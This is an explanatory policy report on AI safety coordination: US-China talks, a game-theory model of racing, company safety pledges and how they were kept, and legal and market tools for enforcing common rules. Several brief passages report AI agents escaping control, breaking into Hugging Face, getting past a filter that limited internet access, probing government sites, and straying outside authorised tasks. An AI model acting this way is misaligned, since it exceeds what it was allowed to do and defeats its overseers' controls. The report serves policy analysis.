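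Wider access to AI without better security would expose developing countries to more misuse, so an agreement has to cover both. Agreement is difficult partly because each side takes a risk by acting first. Developing countries that accept controls have little left to bargain with if the promised chips and money never arrive, and rich countries cannot take back technology if the recipients fail to introduce the promised controls. An agreement could reduce both risks by phasing in access and controls together, for example by supplying more computing power each time a country opens a testing centre.

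### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Under Trump the US and Chinese governments have widened the discussion beyond that question.

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the United States and China warn each other of serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two leaders agreed to set up a warning channel and continue talks on AI's risks and benefits. The White House expected the next session by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,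 2026). *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account, Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

Bessent wanted the next talks to help the two sides share ways of testing models, prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also said that neither side should have illusions about their differences. Two examples of those differences followed within days. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on foreign data centres, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed.

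The other signatories of the San Francisco Declaration are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA, they opposed the theft and smuggling of AI technology and promised to protect the ports, power supplies and networks it depends on. They also promised to act together against "economic coercion" and "non-market policies and practices", the second of which is a phrase American officials commonly use about China. When the State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, it said the initiative was not meant to isolate any country. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied to the declaration that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines. Beijing has a point, because China is the main destination for smuggled chips and a pact against smuggling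 them is bound to be largely about China. Washington can answer that it is entitled to stop theft and smuggling, whoever is responsible.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention military limits. On the same day, however, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times.

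Bessent also gave two different descriptions of the AI agreement. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should start without a human. If a general approved an offensive and then let drones choose the targets, that would satisfy the second version but break the first. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

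Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its enemies. He expects that without clear limits, commanders on either side will rely on a machine's recommendation when they are short of time. Humans would then be involved in every decision without really making it.

In their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting, neither Bessent nor the Chinese government said that the warning channel had started. A few days earlier, senior officials were still contacting each other directly rather than through the channel. The next chance to announce its launch is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

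### A game of restraint and racing

A simple game shows why two governments might keep racing even if both would be better off slowing down. Each government can either restrain its AI development or race. The first number in each cell is what the United States gets, and the second is what China gets. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
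| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, making it a dominant strategy. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Better communication between the leaders doesn't change this, because each country would still gain by breaking a promise to restrain itself.

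Now suppose that inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, and that a country they catch loses *s*, for instance through sanctions. A country that races alone then gets 4 − *ps* on average, compared with 3 if it shows restraint, so neither country gains by cheating as long as *ps* is at least 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be at least 2. If they have only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, it has to be at least about 3.3.

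The penalty must be larger still if inspectors sometimes accuse honest countries of cheating. If they do so with probability *q*, the payoff from restraint falls to 3 − *qs*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *s* ≥ 1. With a 50% chance of catching a cheat and a 10% chance of accusing an honest country, the penalty has to rise from 2 to 2.5.

Penalties may still fail to get restraint started. If each country expects the other to race, and nobody punishes either once the agreement has collapsed, both will race. Other countries could prevent this by punishing anyone who races, whatever the rival does. Racing against a rival that also races would then yield 1 − *ps*, which is no better than the 0 from restraint once *ps* reaches 1. This is the most useful thing middle powers could do in the game, but they would have to hurt the United States or China badly enough, and they depend on both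 for trade.

The game changes if racing alone endangers the country that does it. An AI system that escapes its developer's control, as several did in the summer of 2026, may do damage in the developer's own country. Suppose racing alone is therefore worth only 2. If China restrains itself, the United States now does better to restrain itself too, since 3 is more than 2. If China races, the United States still does better to race, since 1 is more than 0. There are now two stable outcomes, one in which both countries restrain themselves and one in which both race, and each country wants to do what it expects the other to do.

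Trust then matters much more than punishment. If Washington thinks Beijing will restrain itself with probability *x*, restraint is worth 3*x* to Washington on average and racing is worth 2*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + *x*. Restraint is better when *x* is above one half. Inspectors too weak to deter a determined cheat might still raise each side's confidence in the other from 40% to 60%, which would be enough to make restraint the better choice for both.

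But both governments have to see the danger. If American officials believe racing alone is worth 4 while the Chinese believe it is worth 2, the United States will race regardless, and China will expect that and race too. "Whoever wins SI wins" is in effect a claim that the prize for racing alone is very large. Nobody can measure that prize, so evidence about accidents might change a government's choice more than an appeal to cooperate would.

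Governments also play this game repeatedly. In the first version, a country that cheats once gains 1 immediately but sets off permanent racing, which loses it 2 in every later round. Restraint can hold without inspectors if each side quickly sees what the other did and each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before. That reasoning fails if the winner of one round stays ahead for good, as people who talk of winning the AI race expect.

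The game also treats the two countries as equals, though the United States is ahead. China has reason to refuse a freeze at present levels, which would preserve the American lead, while the United States has reason to refuse a slowdown that binds the leaders and lets others catch up. A rule could satisfy both countries' interests as the game defines them and still fail because each thinks the other gains more from it.

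### Interests, trust and definitions

Some disputes arise because governments want incompatible things, others because they do not believe each other, and others because they use the same words to mean different things.

| Dispute | Mainly about | What governments could still agree |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads in AI | Interests | Warnings about serious incidents, which give up no lead |
| Chip exports | Interests | Safety talks that leave chips out, as in September |
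| Access for poorer countries | Interests | Access and security help delivered together, in stages |
| Limits on training | Trust | Exchange of testing methods |
| Secret military projects | Trust | Promises each side has its own reasons to keep, such as human control of nuclear weapons |
| "Human involvement" in military decisions | Definitions | A written list of decisions that a person must make |
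| "Misuse" | Definitions | Joint action against crimes that both countries punish, such as online fraud |

Disputes about definitions are hard to settle partly because vagueness can be useful to both sides. An exact list of military decisions would show each army what the other plans to automate, and might rule out something it wants. Governments also disagree about what counts as "misuse". China's rules on generative AI deal largely with content, so Beijing could consider a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party unsafe, while American law would protect much of the same criticism. Fraud avoids this disagreement, and Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against telephone and online fraud was already working, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

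Better inspection methods would help governments trust each other, though the strongest ones are years away. Until then, the safest agreements are those that a government would keep even if nobody checked. An agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control is probably one, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. A government that expects to win the AI race, however, would not keep a limit on training if nobody checked.

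The warning channel involves all three kinds of dispute, even though it requires little of governments. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese bank during a test. Both governments gain if Washington calls Beijing before Chinese officials conclude that the attack was deliberate. But a government could also make a real attack and then report it as an accident, so Beijing would want evidence, such as the company's records of what the agent did. The company may not want a rival country to read them. The two governments would also have to decide how much damage makes an incident serious, and whether a failed attack counts. A first version could avoid some of these disputes by covering only incidents that do real damage in the other country and by requiring a call within 24 hours, with the evidence to follow.

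## Why do companies not hold to common rules on their own?

A few companies build the most capable models, so in principle they could agree on limits without waiting for the US and Chinese governments. Since 2023, AI companies have signed at least four sets of promises, two at the White House, one in Seoul and one in Paris. They kept the early ones unevenly, and it is too soon to judge the two from autumn 2026. A company that takes more care pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who may never be its customers.

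### What a careful company gains and loses

Suppose a developer could spend three more months testing and repairing a new model. The delay would cost it $500 million in profit and cut the chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage from 5% to 1%. On average, the delay would prevent $800 million of harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But if the company expects to bear only 10% of any damage, waiting saves it an average of $80 million and costs it $500 million. It would wait only if it expected to bear at least 62.5% of the damage.

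A company that waits alone may lose customers for a long time, because those who build their products on a rival's model are slow to come back. It may also lose researchers, who want to work on the newest systems, and investors, who prefer the leader. These losses are much smaller if every rival waits too, so a chief executive can sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to follow it alone.

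Liability gives companies some reason to hold to common rules, but a weak one. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so one with assets of $1 billion would pay for at most 5% of the damage in this example. Victims must also show which model caused the harm and usually that the developer was at fault, which is hard when the attacker used a downloaded copy.

Reputation restrains companies most when the harm is visible and publicly linked to them. Customers and staff can react strongly. *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, an article by the French AI safety group CeSIA, describes how a hundred OpenAI employees urged their chief executive to resist pressure from the US Defense Department early in 2026, while a dispute over the same issue contributed to a boycott of ChatGPT. Large customers such as banks can demand test results before they buy, though they care more about their own data than about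 harm to outsiders, such as a hospital.

Companies also make promises partly to avoid stricter laws. AI companies intended their 2023 promises to the White House to last until regulation covered the same issues. Such promises can make regulation seem less urgent, and companies have less reason to keep them once the threat of regulation recedes.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. It scores the 16 signatories using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

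Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons both to protect their weights from rivals and to keep their methods private, so the low scores probably reflect secrecy more than neglect. Some signatories also hardly develop models at all. The study's stronger finding is that the White House created no way to monitor the promises, so two years later the public still could not tell whether most companies had kept them or had changed their behavior because of them.

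The Seoul commitments of 2024 required companies to publish a safety framework, but eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, among them Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, as well as Western companies such as Mistral AI of France. Two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed.

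Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the 12 frameworks that companies did publish. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a French non-profit. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%.

These marks are for documents, so a company can score badly despite good practices, or score well while breaking its promises. The benchmark is deliberately high, but a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low marks. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, which is a reason to treat that score with caution.

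The frameworks scored highest on who decides whether a model may go ahead, where ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50%. They scored lowest on letting anyone else check or overrule that decision. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and all 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Many kept their options open on serious steps like a pause by using phrases such as "may consider".

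xAI shows how a promise can shrink before anyone tests it. Its draft framework set specific limits on capabilities, and the final version of August 2025 removed them. By then, according to Stelling and colleagues, its model Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's limits for computer attacks. The company had also released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

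### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, but that score was for a version of its policy that it replaced on 24 February 2026. Until then it had promised not to train or release a model unless it had adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead committed to publishing plans for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

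Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If the careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger line, that governments had been slow to act, and that no single company could provide the strongest security that Anthropic's old policy would eventually have required.

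CeSIA accused Anthropic of breaking its flagship commitment while most people were watching its quarrel with the Defense Department. Chris Painter of METR, the testing organisation, told Time that the change was understandable and welcomed the new reports, but he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a pause by one developer does little about the others' models, but its condition cannot serve as a common rule. At most one company can have a significant lead, so if every developer adopted the same condition, all but one could always continue, and in a close race nobody would have to stop. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across all companies at once. The old promise mattered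 because rivals could rely on it in advance, which they could no longer do once it depended on Anthropic's view of the race.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work without a common rule requiring it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier training for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

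OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to limit its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. At the end of the month, Reuters cited a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

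These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes accept a setback. In each case the company's own systems had misbehaved, so it faced the embarrassment and legal danger itself and bore a much larger share of the harm than usual. A company seldom bears such a large share when a criminal misuses its model. OpenAI also set its own terms, saying it would resume training when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. By 1 December AISI was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause had not delayed a newer model for long.

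### Who signed in Washington and who signed in Paris

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), but it has no legal force.

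The Paris Call followed six weeks later. The table shows the company signatories that the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed on 10 November, alongside the accord's signatories and the scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Score of its Seoul framework (2025) | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | 33% | Signed | Signed |
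| Meta | 21% | Signed | Not listed |
| Google | 20% | Signed | Not listed |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not among the signatories | Signed |
| Amazon | 18% | Not among the signatories | Not listed |
| xAI | 16% | Signed | Not listed |
| Nvidia | 16% | Signed | Not listed |
| Cohere | 8% | Not among the signatories | Signed |
| Mistral AI | None published | Not among the signatories | Signed |
| Zhipu | None published | Not among the signatories | Not listed |

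Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. The Paris list includes the company with the lowest score and one that had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, so a signature is weak evidence of a company's record. Four smaller companies on the list (Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia) are missing from the table because Stelling and colleagues did not score them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds a tenth signatory, Sakana AI of Japan.

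It is unclear from the lists why Google, Meta and xAI stayed out. They may have disliked the text, or preferred not to join an international declaration that their own government had not signed, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the Paris discussions. xAI's absence is puzzling because Elon Musk had posted "Dario is right" in September, endorsing Amodei's call to slow the field.

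According to Stanciuc, CeSIA said the Paris Call is weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, since Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement gave no timetable for carrying out the promises, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. But developers did agree to work on internal governance with "independent oversight", which addresses the weakness that Stelling and colleagues found. A later study could check whether they had done so.

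### Companies that see no need to slow down

In September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that companies could judge their own products and did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. That is a reasonable defence of Meta's conduct, but the delay protects nobody from another company's model. Meta has also objected to rules as such. When it refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

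Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, argues that secrecy is the real danger and wants companies to develop AI in the open so that others can find the faults. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe," he said in June 2025 while criticizing Amodei, Fortune reported. Nvidia also sells the chips that developers need to move faster.

Companies can sign a safety declaration and still want AI to be adopted faster. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". He also said that it needed to spread faster, especially in the global South, according to allAfrica.

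### The law on agreements between rivals

Rivals that agreed to delay releasing their models could break competition law, because a joint delay limits what customers can buy, much as a cartel does. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. In the United States, guilty executives can go to prison and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

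Safety is a poor defence in American courts for companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to stop racing because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

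Competition law is strict about agreements between rivals because rivals can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. All three had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on doing so. AI developers that wrote their own safety standard could likewise settle on a low one.

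Competition law usually allows companies to share warnings about attacks, develop open technical standards and lobby together for legislation. It also allows a company to pause development alone, so competition law is not the reason so few companies do. But the law is unclear about the agreements that would matter most. In December 2024 the American authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, which made it harder for cautious lawyers to approve new kinds of cooperation.

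Governments can remove the obstacle that competition law creates. The Defense Production Act gives American companies a defence against competition claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) suggests other arrangements. Developers could each hire the same auditor and commit to pausing when it finds dangerous capabilities in any of their models, or a regulator could order the pause. An arrangement looks less like a cartel the more the decision to pause rests with a public authority.

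### What could make common rules hold

The chemical industry's experience suggests that voluntary rules need penalties. American chemical companies created a programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, which killed thousands of people in India. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other companies, at a time when the programme had no real penalties.

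American nuclear operators did better after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up an institute that inspects and grades every plant, and their shared insurer takes the grades into account. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that the operators feared another accident anywhere would close all their plants. A public regulator also backed the institute. AI companies are less exposed to each other's failures and, unlike most nuclear operators at the time, compete for the same customers.

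**Outside auditors** make other penalties possible, because nobody can punish a breach without knowing about it. But under the White House Accord, each company picks its own auditors. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo and colleagues (2013) let some factories choose and pay their own pollution auditors, while other factories were randomly assigned auditors paid from a common fund. The auditors chosen by factories routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The assigned auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI auditors would also need permission to judge results. Anthropic's earlier policy provided for yearly outside reviews, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures.

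Macron wants to make **market access** depend on following the Paris principles. In the example at the start of this section, the company loses $420 million on balance by waiting, so the threat of losing a market that brings in more profit than that would change its decision. The principles would first have to be turned into requirements that an official can check.

**Public purchasing** works the same way and needs no new law, since a health ministry can refuse to buy an untested model. But governments can also use it for other ends. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department punished Anthropic for refusing to lift limits on the military use of its models. CeSIA quotes a New York Times columnist who called this by far the worst punishment the government had inflicted on a large American company since at least the start of the century. Other companies may have concluded that keeping a safety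 rule can lose them customers.

**Insurance** would turn a remote danger into a yearly bill. If the law required the developer in the example to insure all $20 billion of possible damage, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the extra tests and $200 million with them. The tests would then save $800 million, more than the $500 million they cost. Finding an insurer would be difficult, because there is little history for setting a price and one flaw could cause thousands of claims at once. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary policies, according to the Financial Times. Nuclear operators solved a similar problem by pooling their risk. If an accident exceeded one plant's insurance, all of them would have to contribute, which brings the total cover to about $16 billion.

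National law can give the shared promises legal force, and California and the EU have started to do this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as one. The maximum fine is only 0.25% of the cost of a $400 million model. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, since one that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break its promise. The EU's code of practice partly avoids this by listing what a framework must contain.

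If countries adopted the same standard, companies would not face different rules in each market and would have fewer places to go to escape regulation. Governments have not promised to do this. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews.
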